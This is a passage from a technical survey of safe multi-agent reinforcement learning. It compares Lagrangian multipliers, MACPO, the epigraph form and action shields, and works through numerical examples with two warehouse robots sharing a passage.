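For a single agent, Zhang, Yang and colleagues use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, because one multiplier for all states tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Such a network can wrongly penalise safe states near a hazard, or lose what it learned about a hazard that the agent has stopped visiting. Their convergence proof assumes that the return is concave and the constraint convex in the policy, which is not generally true for neural-network policies.

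Multipliers also need some slack in the budget. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies teams whose constraints depend on one another, assumes the Slater condition, that at least one policy stays under every budget by some amount δ. The ideal multiplier is at most the return the team would lose by switching to that policy, divided by δ, so a smaller δ allows a larger multiplier. The best mixture of Race and Yield earns 43.8, and Yield earns 40 and stays 0.095 under budget, so the limit is 3.84/0.095, again about 40.4.

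Some methods cap the multiplier. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier, updates it after every episode and limits it to a fixed maximum. This stops penalties from growing without limit, but with a cap of 30, the warehouse team would still race in every episode.

### Meeting a budget with occasional danger

With a budget of 0.1, the team does best by racing in about 19% of episodes and yielding in the rest. If *f* is the share of episodes with Race, the expected cost is 0.005 + 0.495*f*, which reaches 0.1 at *f* = 0.192. The expected return is 40 + 20*f*, or 43.8. The team therefore averages 3.8 more points than if it always yielded, but it is dangerous in about one episode in five.

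At the ideal multiplier of 40.4, Race and Yield both have a penalised score of 39.8, so the penalty alone cannot determine the right mixture, as in the earlier two-state example.

The robots also need to agree on when to race. Suppose robot A is the one that waits under Yield, and each robot independently decides to race with probability 0.192. They both race in only 3.7% of episodes. In another 15.5%, A races while B enters the passage expecting A to wait. If one in five of those episodes leads to a five-step contact, the expected cost rises to about 0.18, well over the budget. In the remaining mismatches, A waits and B goes first, which is harmless.

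Giving both robots the same random number at the start of each episode solves this. The simulator can supply the number, and real robots can compute it from a common clock, without communicating once they start moving. Without a shared number, the team may be unable to reach the mixture that the theory assumes. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, relies on a 2019 result that a constrained problem and its multiplier version have the same best value. That result holds for a single controller that can randomise over all its actions, but two robots with separate policies can correlate their choices only if they both observe a common signal.

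A designer who never wants the robots to race should set a limit so strict that even occasional racing would violate it, or remove Race from the available actions.

### Hard limits on each update

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) is designed to keep every update within budget instead of correcting violations afterwards. It limits how far a policy may change in one update to a trust region, where data from the old policy still gives a reasonable estimate of how the new one will perform. MACPO measures the change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities move further apart.

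In each round, the exact version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. For every action, compute its *advantage*, which is how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's average in that state.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let the first agent choose the new policy with the highest estimated return, among those that stay in its trust region and keep its estimated cost, plus an allowance for error, within budget.
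4. Let each later agent do the same, taking into account the policies already updated, with a trust region small enough to protect the other agents' budgets too.

A simplified example with one parameter shows the difference from a multiplier. Suppose the warehouse team directly controls *f*, the share of episodes in which it races, and may change it by at most 0.05 per update (the trust region). It starts at *f* = 0.5, with an expected cost of 0.25 and a budget of 0.1. No permitted change can meet the budget, so the algorithm takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows. After six such steps, *f* is 0.2. The next update can meet the budget, so the algorithm sets *f* to 0.192, the best share within the budget, and keeps it there without overshooting.

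### What the theorem guarantees

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* proves that the exact algorithm never lowers the return and never exceeds a budget. The proof rests on a bound for each agent's cost:

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν Σ *D*ₕ, with ν = 4γ*A*_max / (1 − γ)².

Here *D*ₕ is the largest KL divergence between agent *h*'s old and new policies across all states, and *A*_max is the largest absolute cost advantage. The sum covers all agents because each can affect the others' later costs.

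The guarantee requires exact advantages for every state and action. It also requires a starting policy that already satisfies the constraints, because the size of each trust region depends on how much of the budgets remains. The theorem allows the return to stay the same, so a team that starts with Stay and never moves satisfies it.

The practical version replaces most of the exact quantities with approximations. Neural networks estimate the advantages from samples, and the trust region limits the average KL divergence over sampled states instead of the maximum over all states. The algorithm also approximates the return and cost linearly and the divergence quadratically. Because of these approximations, an update can exceed the budget, which is one reason the algorithm needs its recovery step. The formula for that step covers only one constraint per agent.

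The experiments also allowed much larger steps than the theorem does. They used γ = 0.99, which makes ν equal to 39,600 times *A*_max. The budget for the ant tasks was 0.2. Even if the current cost is zero, *A*_max is only 1 and the estimated cost does not change, the theorem limits the sum of all agents' divergences to 0.2/39,600, or about 0.000005. The experiments on these tasks allowed an average divergence of 0.0065, more than a thousand times as much. Smaller steps would have made training impractically slow, but with steps this large, the good results provide little evidence about the theorem.

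### MAPPO-Lagrangian and the 2021 experiments

The same paper introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, a simpler method that adds multipliers to MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. For each action, it subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and trains the policy on the result. It uses PPO's clipping instead of an explicit trust region, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%. Clipping avoids the large matrix MACPO needs to describe its trust region but, as *SafeDiSTL* points out, gives up the bounds that a trust region provides.

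The paper tested both methods on robot tasks divided among several agents, with five random seeds. It compared them with three algorithms that ignore costs, namely MAPPO, IPPO (agents learn independently) and HAPPO (agents update in turn). Both constrained methods started from unsafe policies and quickly brought costs to zero or nearly zero, while the other three largely violated the constraints. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward, and on the ant tasks it earned more than ordinary MAPPO. Neither constrained method earned more than HAPPO on any task.

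The comparison with HAPPO gives a rough estimate of how much reward is given up for safety, though part of the gap may come from differences between the learning methods. Because the starting policies were unsafe, the experiments did not test whether MACPO stays within budget from the first update, as the theorem guarantees for a safe start.

It is less clear how much MAPPO-Lagrangian's multipliers contributed. The paper's pseudocode resets them to zero for each agent in every round, but its list of settings gives a coefficient of 0.78 and a learning rate of 0.001. Zhang, So and colleagues report that the official code uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so the multiplier depends almost entirely on its initial value. At that rate, a million updates with a violation of 1 would raise it by 0.1. Anyone who runs this code without changing the rate is in effect training with a fixed penalty. Plotting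 λ during training would show whether it changes.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, looked for a cheaper alternative to MACPO. They note that its updates often break the constraints, and that the recovery steps can undo progress and waste samples. Their method, MAFOCOPS, first works out the ideal new policy without worrying about whether a neural network can represent it. It multiplies the old probability of each action by

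exp{(reward advantage − *v* × cost advantage) / *k*}

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The temperature *k* is fixed, and a smaller value makes the policy greedier. The multiplier *v* rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls otherwise, up to a maximum. The method then trains the network to imitate this policy, leaving out states where the network has already changed too much.

In tests with five seeds and ten million samples per task, all three constrained methods met their budgets on the ant and half-cheetah tasks, and MAFOCOPS did best overall. The budgets, 25 to 50, were much looser than in 2021 because Zhao and colleagues set them at half the cost that unconstrained teams incurred early in training. MAPPO-Lagrangian needed different settings for different kinds of task, while the other two methods used the same settings throughout. On a task with robotic hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian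 showed the delay and overshoot that multipliers tend to produce. Its cost stayed too high for a while and then dropped suddenly, along with much of the reward.

### Why multipliers misbehave at a budget of zero

A designer who wants zero-violation safety might simply set the budget to 0. The multiplier rule then becomes

λ ← λ + η*C*(π).

The cost is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. In the warehouse with η = 50, two updates with Race raise λ to 50, and the team switches to Yield. Each update with Yield adds 0.25 to λ. After about 31,800 more updates, λ passes 8,000 and the team permanently switches to Stay.

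That answer is correct for these three policies. But suppose the robots could also learn the contact-free crossing suggested earlier, which uses a radio check. They would probably touch many times while learning it, and every contact would permanently raise λ. By the time they had learned it, the penalty could be far larger than necessary.

A large multiplier also makes individual updates erratic. At λ = 8,000, a five-step contact subtracts 40,000 points from an episode whose return is about 40. One such episode will outweigh everything else the team could have learned from the batch. The Slater condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero, so the earlier limit on the ideal multiplier no longer applies.

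Zhang, So and colleagues tested this by raising MAPPO-Lagrangian's learning rate for λ to 0.003, the lowest value at which it did not ignore safety. Training became unstable, and the method performed worst of all those compared on their particle tasks with three agents. With the original tiny rate, the results depended on λ's starting value. Starting at 1 gave good task performance but frequent violations, while starting at 5 gave teams that were safer but much worse at the task.

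### The epigraph form

Zhang, So and colleagues avoid multipliers by rewriting the problem. Let *T*(π) be the task cost, which measures how badly the team does its task and has nothing to do with safety. In the warehouse, it could be the number of steps needed for both deliveries. Let *G*(π) be the worst violation at any step, positive if the robots overlap and negative if they always keep some clearance. The epigraph form adds a number *z* as an upper limit on the task cost:

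minimise *z* subject to *T*(π) ≤ *z* and *G*(π) ≤ 0.

This has the same solution as minimising *T* directly, but it splits into two easier problems. For any given *z*, the inner problem is to find the policy that minimises

max{*G*(π), *T*(π) − *z*}.

The outer problem is to find the smallest *z* for which this minimum is zero or less. Both requirements then hold.

Suppose the warehouse robots move without randomness. Race takes 40 steps and has an overlap of 3 cm. The policy with the radio check takes 65 steps and keeps a clearance of 20 cm. Stay uses all 100 steps and keeps a clearance of 900 cm. The table shows the value of the inner problem for each policy.

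| Limit *z* | Race | Radio check | Stay | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 15 | 50 | 3, not feasible |
| 65 | 3 | 0 | 35 | 0, feasible |
| 80 | 3 | −15 | 20 | −15, feasible |
| 200 | 3 | −20 | −100 | −100, feasible |

The smallest feasible limit is 65, which selects the radio check. Race does not qualify at any limit. A very high *z* makes the task irrelevant, so the safest policy is selected, while a very low *z* makes only speed matter. Because *z* is subtracted from the task cost, a large value does not magnify the updates as a large multiplier does.

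The Def-MARL algorithm trains one policy for many values of *z* at once. Each episode starts with a random *z*, which the policy receives as an extra input. After every step, the algorithm subtracts the task cost just incurred from *z*, so *z* is always the limit on the team's remaining task cost. One central critic estimates the remaining task cost, and each agent has a separate critic that uses the agent's observations to estimate its worst future violation.

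During execution, each agent searches for the smallest *z* at which its own critic predicts no violation. In theory, agents in contact with each other should then all adopt the highest of these values, which comes from the agent in the most danger. The agents did not exchange values in the experiments, and a separate test found that doing so made little difference.

The critics' estimates can be wrong, so Def-MARL also requires a safety buffer. In one task with three agents, going from no buffer to the largest one raised the share of agents that stayed safe from 93.4% to 100%, but also raised the task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. The designer still has to choose between safety and task performance, but the buffer's effect is more predictable than a penalty weight's.

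### Def-MARL in simulation and on drones

Zhang, So and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks, with three seeds and 32 starting positions. In six, agents in a particle world had to reach goals, form shapes, pass through a corridor or stay within communication range. The other two used half-cheetahs from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The comparison methods were fixed penalties at three weights and MAPPO-Lagrangian at three settings.

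Def-MARL was about as safe as the most conservative of these methods and performed the tasks about as well as the most aggressive, with the same settings throughout. None of the other methods did consistently well on all eight tasks. In the corridor, all three agents trained with Def-MARL got through and covered the three goals, whereas the teams trained with penalties had left an agent behind or given up.

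In the six particle tasks, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole episode. Because these are percentages of agents rather than episodes, a rate of 98% with three agents could mean a violation in as many as 6% of episodes. The method is designed for zero violations but still produces some, and Zhang, So and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold when training is inexact.

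They then tested the trained policies on small Crazyflie drones against model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans a few moves ahead using a model of the drones' motion. They ran each method from 16 starting positions per task.

| Measure | Def-MARL | Central planner | Separate planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, three drones: success rate | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Inspection, two drones: runs without a safety failure | 100% | 100% | 43.75% |
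| Inspection: average steps with the target out of sight | 85.5 | 206 | 251 |

In the corridor, the central planner sent only the nearest drone towards the goals. The planner's success rate rose to 87.5% when the researchers assigned a goal to each drone, as they had done for the separate planners. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones in the same space. In the inspection task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close. Drones trained with Def-MARL learned to wait on different sides of an obstacle and take turns.

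The flights are impressive, but they do not show that Def-MARL beats penalties or multipliers on real hardware, because no other learning method was tested in flight. A team that failed in one run out of ten would still have about a 19% chance of completing 16 runs without a failure. A safety failure meant entering another drone's safety radius, which was larger than the drone. The method's theory leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays, all of which would matter in a warehouse.

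### Larger teams

Central training takes more computing resources as teams grow. Zhang, So and colleagues ran out of graphics memory with more than 16 agents. MACPO also requires trust-region calculations. Zhao and colleagues found that MACPO's performance fell on a many-legged robot divided among six agents.

One solution is to train a small team and copy its policy to a larger team. This works if each agent's network can handle any number of neighbours, as graph neural networks can by combining messages from nearby agents. Zhang, So and colleagues trained Def-MARL with eight agents and tested it with up to 512 at the same density. The share of agents that stayed safe was 99.8% with 32 agents and 99.5% with 512, which still leaves an average of between two and three unsafe agents per episode in the larger team.

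Du and colleagues combine a graph network with a version of MACPO that can recover from several violated constraints at once. The recovery step gives each violated constraint a weight that grows exponentially with its excess over the budget, and ignores constraints that are satisfied. If an agent exceeds one limit by 2 and another by 1, the weights are about 73% and 27%. The weights depend on the units used for each constraint, as with combined STL margins.

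They trained teams of three, six and nine agents to reach separate goals without colliding, with a budget of one collision per agent. The table gives the average cost over 100 test runs, followed by the share of runs in which every agent reached its goal. In all three methods, the agents shared one policy network.

| Method | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 2.06, 100% | 4.11, 93% | 7.00, 3% |
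| Graph network with a fixed penalty | 3.93, 98% | 11.65, 52% | 14.03, 0% |
| MACPO with memory | 7.72, 87% | 23.52, 0% | 38.20, 0% |

The costs appear to be totals for the team. If so, Du and colleagues' agents had about 0.7 to 0.8 collisions each and met their budget, while the MACPO agents had between 2.6 and 4.2 each and exceeded theirs. The budget did not help teams of nine agents complete the task. Even with the best method, at least one agent almost always failed to reach a goal.

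Copying the policy trained with three agents worked much better. With up to 96 agents, more than 90% of runs succeeded, perhaps partly because episodes were twice as long. Collisions stayed below five per agent, which is low compared with the other methods, but a single run could still have hundreds.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons mostly favour the epigraph form, but they come from researchers who propose versions of it. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) found that MACPO strongly rejected violations but was too conservative, and it describes methods with multipliers as unstable when safety requirements are tight. Its own method performed poorly when a collision penalty replaced the epigraph form. With such a penalty, the predicted value jumps between states that lead to a collision and states that just avoid one, and neural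 networks have trouble learning the jump. The epigraph form makes this boundary smoother.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) compared the same three approaches on a problem where the constraint concerns exploration rather than safety. In a corridor task, a fixed weight of 0.1 worked well, while 0.02 and 1 did worse. The multiplier method needed a high starting value to keep the agents coordinated. The epigraph method did well on every task. These results support the complaint about tuning, but they don't show how well the approaches prevent collisions.

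*SafeDiSTL*, a paper from outside this group, checked three of the older methods by training them on a transport task with one obstacle and a shared constraint. It tested each method with six seeds and 500 starting positions per seed. The last column is the safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the team both reached the goal and kept to the constraint.

| Method | Return | Reached the goal | Kept to the constraint | Safe success |
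|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 133.7 | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 105.5 | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| MACPO | 49.3 | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |

MACPO was neither safe nor useful here, despite its near-zero costs in 2021 and its reputation for caution. Its hard limits evidently do not hold on every task, and the practical algorithm has no guarantee that they will.

The multiplier tripled the share of episodes that satisfied the constraint, but the team reached the goal less than half as often. If safety and success had been unrelated, about 11% of episodes with the multiplier would have had both. Only 7% did, so the team was less likely to finish in safe episodes than in unsafe ones. Constraint satisfaction alone would show a large improvement over ordinary MAPPO, even though the team completed no more safe deliveries than before.

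## Blocking unsafe joint actions before they are executed

Penalties, multipliers and hard limits all try to change which actions the agents choose. A shield leaves the choice to the agents and intervenes before the simulator carries it out. At every step, the shield

1. receives the joint action that the agents propose;
2. tests that action against a model or a rule;
3. passes it on unchanged if it is safe, and replaces it if it is not.

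Control engineers call a shield a safety filter. Some shields instead give each agent a mask, a list of the actions it may choose from, so that no agent can propose a forbidden action.

A team that learns to avoid collisions from a cost signal has to experience some first, and it may still collide afterwards if it hasn't learned well enough. A shield can prevent even the first collision, but it needs a model that predicts collisions correctly, and it usually has to keep running after training.

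### Shields built from a formal rule

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) builds shields for teams from a rule and a coarse model of the environment. The rule is written in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL whose statements are either true or false. The model records only what matters for the rule. For two agents in a row of cells, the distance between them is enough. A program removes every state that breaks the rule, then repeatedly removes states in which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set, and the shield permits only joint actions that keep the system inside it.

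Suppose a blue agent is in cell 3 and an orange one is in cell 4, and each can go left, go right or stay. If blue chose to stay and orange chose to go left, they would collide, so the shield makes orange stay and gives it a penalty of 1. The shield changes as few agents' actions as possible, but sometimes it could change either agent's action. For example, if blue chose to go right and orange chose to go left, the shield could reverse either agent's direction, and the agent it reversed would receive the penalty.

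On four small maps with two agents each, teams without a shield still collided after training, while shielded teams never did. The shielded teams also reached their targets in fewer steps on three of the maps. Raising the collision penalty was not an adequate substitute for a shield. The higher penalty slowed down agents that learned independently, and on two maps they stopped pursuing their targets.

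A single central shield has to cover every joint action and joint position, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on these maps. They therefore split each map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells and gave each block its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is.

In two tasks with four agents, split shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without them, the same algorithm caused about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. The shielded team earned less reward in the second task. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method that computes shields while the agents are running, instead of preparing them all in advance.

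### Abstract models and probabilities

A rule that forbids all risk is useless when every route carries some risk. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) considers three agents that collect flags in a building with security cameras. The full problem has about 820 million states, compared with 15,000 for one agent. The method merges the full problem's states into a small abstract model, where each action is a whole sequence of an agent's moves.

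A model checker, a program that tests whether a model satisfies a formula, then examines possible team plans. The formulas are written in probabilistic computation tree logic, which can state, for example, that the chance of agent 2 ever being caught is below 0.3. For safety, the abstract model assumes that agents are always fully exposed to the cameras. The camera at Room B catches an agent with probability 0.15 on each pass. If the passes are independent, going in and out carries a risk of 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28, which is within agent 2's limit. The camera at Room A catches an agent with probability 0.18 on each pass, so the same trip there carries a risk of about 0.33 and is ruled out. Agent 1's risk must stay below 0.15, so it may not pass either camera even once.

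During training, the shield blocks any action that departs from the approved plan, and the agent stays in place and receives a reward of −1. El Mqirmi and colleagues expect the agent to learn from this which actions are unsafe, so that it no longer needs the shield after training.

### Control barrier functions

Robots that move continuously have too many states to list. A control barrier function is a margin *h* whose rate of decrease the shield limits. With discrete time steps, the condition is

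*h*(*s*_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − κ) *h*(*s*_t), with 0 < κ ≤ 1.

A margin that starts at or above zero then never becomes negative, because at least a fraction 1 − κ of it must remain after each step. In continuous time, the condition is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where α is a positive constant.

For example, a robot drives straight at a wall, and its policy always proposes a speed of 2 m/s. Let *h* be the gap in metres, with steps of 0.1 seconds and κ = 0.1. At speed *v*, the gap shrinks by 0.1*v* per step, and the condition allows it to shrink by at most 0.1*h*, so the speed in metres per second may not exceed the gap in metres.

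| Gap (m) | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Speed executed (m/s) | Gap one step later (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.46 |

The robot slows down smoothly and never touches the wall. A larger κ lets it keep its speed for longer, and it may then be unable to brake fast enough. With κ = 0.5, the speed limit is five times the gap, so the robot continues at 2 m/s until the wall is 0.4 metres away. One step later, the gap is 0.2 metres and the limit is 1 m/s. The warehouse robots can brake at no more than 2 m/s², or 0.2 m/s per step, so no available action meets the condition.

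Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note in *Safety Filtering While Training* that a control barrier function does not guarantee that the robot can carry out the command. The braking margin, which is the gap minus the braking distance, solves this problem here because full braking leaves it unchanged, so at least one available action always meets the condition. For more complicated robots, finding a suitable function is a research problem in itself. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) uses value functions to define one for several agents whose motion is uncertain.

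With two robots approaching each other, the same settings require *v*₁ + *v*₂ ≤ *h*. The shield usually picks the permitted joint action closest to the proposed one, measured by the sum of squared changes. If the gap is 2 metres and the robots propose 2 and 1 m/s, it executes 1.5 and 0.5 m/s. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use this method with three agents and a neural network that estimates how each action will affect the constraints. Their agents had no collisions in training or testing when they started from safe positions and there were no disturbances. But when agents constrain one another, the calculation can have no solution, so the preferred version permits violations but penalises them heavily.

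### Predictive shields with a backup policy

A predictive shield checks whether the agents could still escape danger after a proposed action. It simulates the action followed by a backup policy, such as full braking, and accepts the action only if the whole simulated path is safe.

Suppose the two warehouse robots are 2.3 metres apart and moving towards each other, each at 2 m/s. If both keep their speed for one step of 0.1 seconds, the gap falls to 1.9 metres. They would then need 2 metres to stop, so the shield rejects the joint action. If only robot B brakes, the gap falls to 1.91 metres, but the pair now needs only 1.81 metres to stop, so one robot on the backup policy is enough for this step. According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), an earlier multi-agent method is based on the same observation, but its shield is centralised and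 does not scale.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a more elaborate version for a single simulated drone. It plans 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second, and looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the drone within its limits. The plan must end in a set of states where a simple controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely, provided the model's errors do not exceed a stated size.

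When the researchers moved to a real drone, they measured errors as large as 0.127. Because the measurements contained many outliers, they designed the shield for errors only up to 0.052, so the formal guarantee does not cover those outliers. The shield also treated the limits as soft so that it could always find an action, and a small share of training steps violated them.

### Shields learned from experience

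Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do without a model. Each agent has a network *F*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ) that scores its own actions between 0 and 1, and its mask contains the actions that score above 0.5. The networks train together as parts of one prediction of whether a joint action is safe:

*F*(*s*, **a**) = max{*D*(*s*, **a**), minᵢ *F*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ)}.

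After an unsafe joint action, training pushes *F* towards zero. This requires a low minimum score, so at least one agent's mask must exclude the action it took. The extra network *D* accounts for joint actions that are safe even though the masks exclude them. Dividing each agent's scores by its highest score guarantees that at least one action always remains available. Each agent checks only its own actions, which avoids a search over joint actions.

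At a junction where two cars crash only if both go, this training must remove "go" from at least one car's mask. The networks therefore determine which car gives way, although no one specified which car should.

In a grid world and two kitchen layouts from the game *Overcooked*, teams with learned shields eventually stopped taking unsafe actions. In the grid world, a collision ended the episode and every step carried a small penalty, so agents at first learned to collide immediately. The shield soon blocked this, while unshielded teams had to find a better strategy by chance. In the kitchens, a large collision penalty stopped the agents from learning anything useful, and the shielded team received nearly as much reward as the unshielded one.

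A learned shield cannot prevent the collisions it learns from, which is acceptable in a simulator. The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that every state has a safe joint action. The warehouse robots have momentum, so the second assumption fails once they are too close to stop in time.

### Actions that are safe only if another agent waits

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a choice like the one at the junction to show how separate shields can block safe joint actions. A central shield forbids only "both go" and leaves three joint actions. If each agent has its own mask, which must be safe whatever the other does, neither mask can allow "go". Only "both wait" is left, even if the team would earn the most reward by letting agent 1 through.

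Control barrier functions have the same problem. If each robot in the passage gets half of the joint speed limit, a robot facing a stationary partner 2 metres away is limited to 1 m/s, although 2 m/s would be safe.

Adalat and colleagues use contracts to restore the lost actions. A contract assigns each agent a promise, such as "agent 2 always waits", that the other agents' masks may rely on. Before training, a program checks that the promises together imply the safety rule and that the agents can keep them. In the largest tasks, it examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts and approved at most 390. During training, a second algorithm tries the approved contracts in turn and more often uses those that yield the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, because the proof covers an entire episode under one contract.

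In three of the six test tasks, no set of separate masks could enforce the chosen rule. One was a warehouse where an empty robot must not block a loaded one. Blocking depends on both robots' moves in the same step, so a mask that guards against every possible move by the other robot can leave no permitted actions. In tasks where ordinary separate shields worked, agents using contracts earned higher returns, close to those under a central shield. The team can reach the best safe return only if the list of contracts includes one that permits it.

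### How a shield can stop both robots for ever

A shield can also guarantee safety and still prevent the agents from completing their task. Suppose each warehouse robot has a shield that stops it from entering the passage while the other robot is inside or approaching. Both robots reach their entrances at step 10 and propose to enter. Each shield detects the other robot and substitutes "wait". Nothing has changed at step 11, so both robots keep waiting until the episode ends.

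The team's cost and return are both 0, as under Stay. The rule only forbids certain events, so two stationary robots satisfy it. Further training may not help, since the shields override every proposal to enter. One robot would have to back away from its entrance, and the reward doesn't encourage this until the robot has tried it by chance.

A priority rule breaks the symmetry:

- Robot A may enter whenever the passage is empty.
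- Robot B may enter only if the passage is empty and A is not approaching.

| Step | Without priority | With priority for A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Both wait | A enters, B waits |
| 20 | Both wait | A drives on, B waits |
| 35 | Both wait | A is out, B enters |
| 60 | Both wait | B is out, both deliveries complete |

The robots can never be inside together, because neither may enter while the other is inside, and they cannot enter at the same step because B must wait while A is approaching. "Approaching" must include every position from which A could enter before B had time to react. The team takes 60 steps, as under Yield, and earns 40, but avoids the one contact in a thousand episodes that occurs under Yield.

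The rule has its own failure. If A breaks down beside its entrance, B waits for ever. The designer can let priority expire after a fixed time, provided that both robots apply the change at the same moment. In the logs, a deadlock shows up as long runs of steps in which the shield overrides both robots and neither moves. (Melcer and colleagues use "deadlock" differently, for a state that has no safe action.)

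Priority rules extend to larger teams. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* puts the agents in order, and each may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. Some simulators also contain a priority rule that is easy to overlook. In one of Adalat and colleagues' tasks, the simulator cancels the lower-numbered agent's move when two agents propose to enter the same cell. Agents trained there never experience that collision, and real robots would need the same rule.

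### What the learner records when the shield steps in

When a shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can store the proposed action or the executed one. Algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's choices, need the proposed action. The training data then pair a dangerous action with the harmless result of the action that replaced it.

At a gap of 1 metre, the robot facing the wall may drive at up to 1 m/s. Proposals of 1.2, 2 and 3 m/s are all reduced to 1 m/s, so they lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. An accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value, so the policy gets no training signal that 3 m/s is worse than 1.2 m/s.

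*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without any knowledge of the shield can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind, provided the shield stays in place. This result concerns the limit of training, and aliasing can still make learning slow or unstable before then.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

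reward − *w* × (proposed action − executed action)².

In the example, with *w* = 1, the three proposals now lose 0.04, 1 and 4 points. Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on four tasks. With one common algorithm, the penalties clearly improved performance in two balancing tasks, improved it slightly in managing a building's energy, and slightly reduced it in a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles. With another algorithm, too large a weight made performance much worse on one balancing task. The designer must therefore tune a penalty weight again, although a poor choice no longer causes collisions while the shield is running.

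Another approach builds the shield into the policy network, so that the training algorithm can calculate how each correction depends on the proposed action. Without changes, several of these training runs failed to converge. Extra training terms fixed this and sometimes gave the best results, but the method took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

Learned shields also disturb training because the mask changes as training proceeds. Melcer and colleagues saw policies in which the most likely action was about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next. When the shield then banned that action, the next update was large enough to cause numerical errors. They prevented training from widening such ratios beyond roughly 500 million to one, and trained the scores of banned actions to match the score of the worst permitted action.

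### Taking the shield away

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how much a policy comes to depend on its shield. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that went slightly outside the drone's permitted area, then tested each policy with and without the shield. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
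| Shield, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Shield, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Shield, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Shield, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with the best return under the shield performed very poorly without it. A shield penalty of 10 removed most of this dependence with little loss of return, though results without the shield varied widely between runs. Every policy still broke the safety limits when it flew without the shield, so a high return did not show that a policy was safe. Whether agents can discard a shield after learning from its penalties therefore needs testing in each case.

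Training with the shield had clear benefits as long as the shield stayed on. About 0.2% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 83% in ordinary training. The shielded drone needed 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return in a simulator took about twice as long. On a real drone, shielded training raised the return by up to 20% over a policy trained with neither the shield nor a penalty for violations, but by only 1.5% over a policy trained with the penalty.

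Other recent work also supports training with the shield on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) found that a drifting car learned faster with a safety filter and needed fewer corrections as its policy improved. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal without being caught by an opponent, while an unshielded one never learned to escape. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains players in a two-player game with the shield they will use after training, so that they learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and trains the shield separately on stored experience, including old unsafe steps, so that the shield stays accurate near unsafe states after the policy has stopped visiting them.

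Most of these experiments involve one learner. In a team, agents could also come to depend on their partners' shields. For example, a warehouse robot trained only beside shielded partners has never encountered one that fails to stop. If the designer later removes one robot's shield, the others may be unprepared, even if their own shields still work.

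## Dividing the blame for a shared violation

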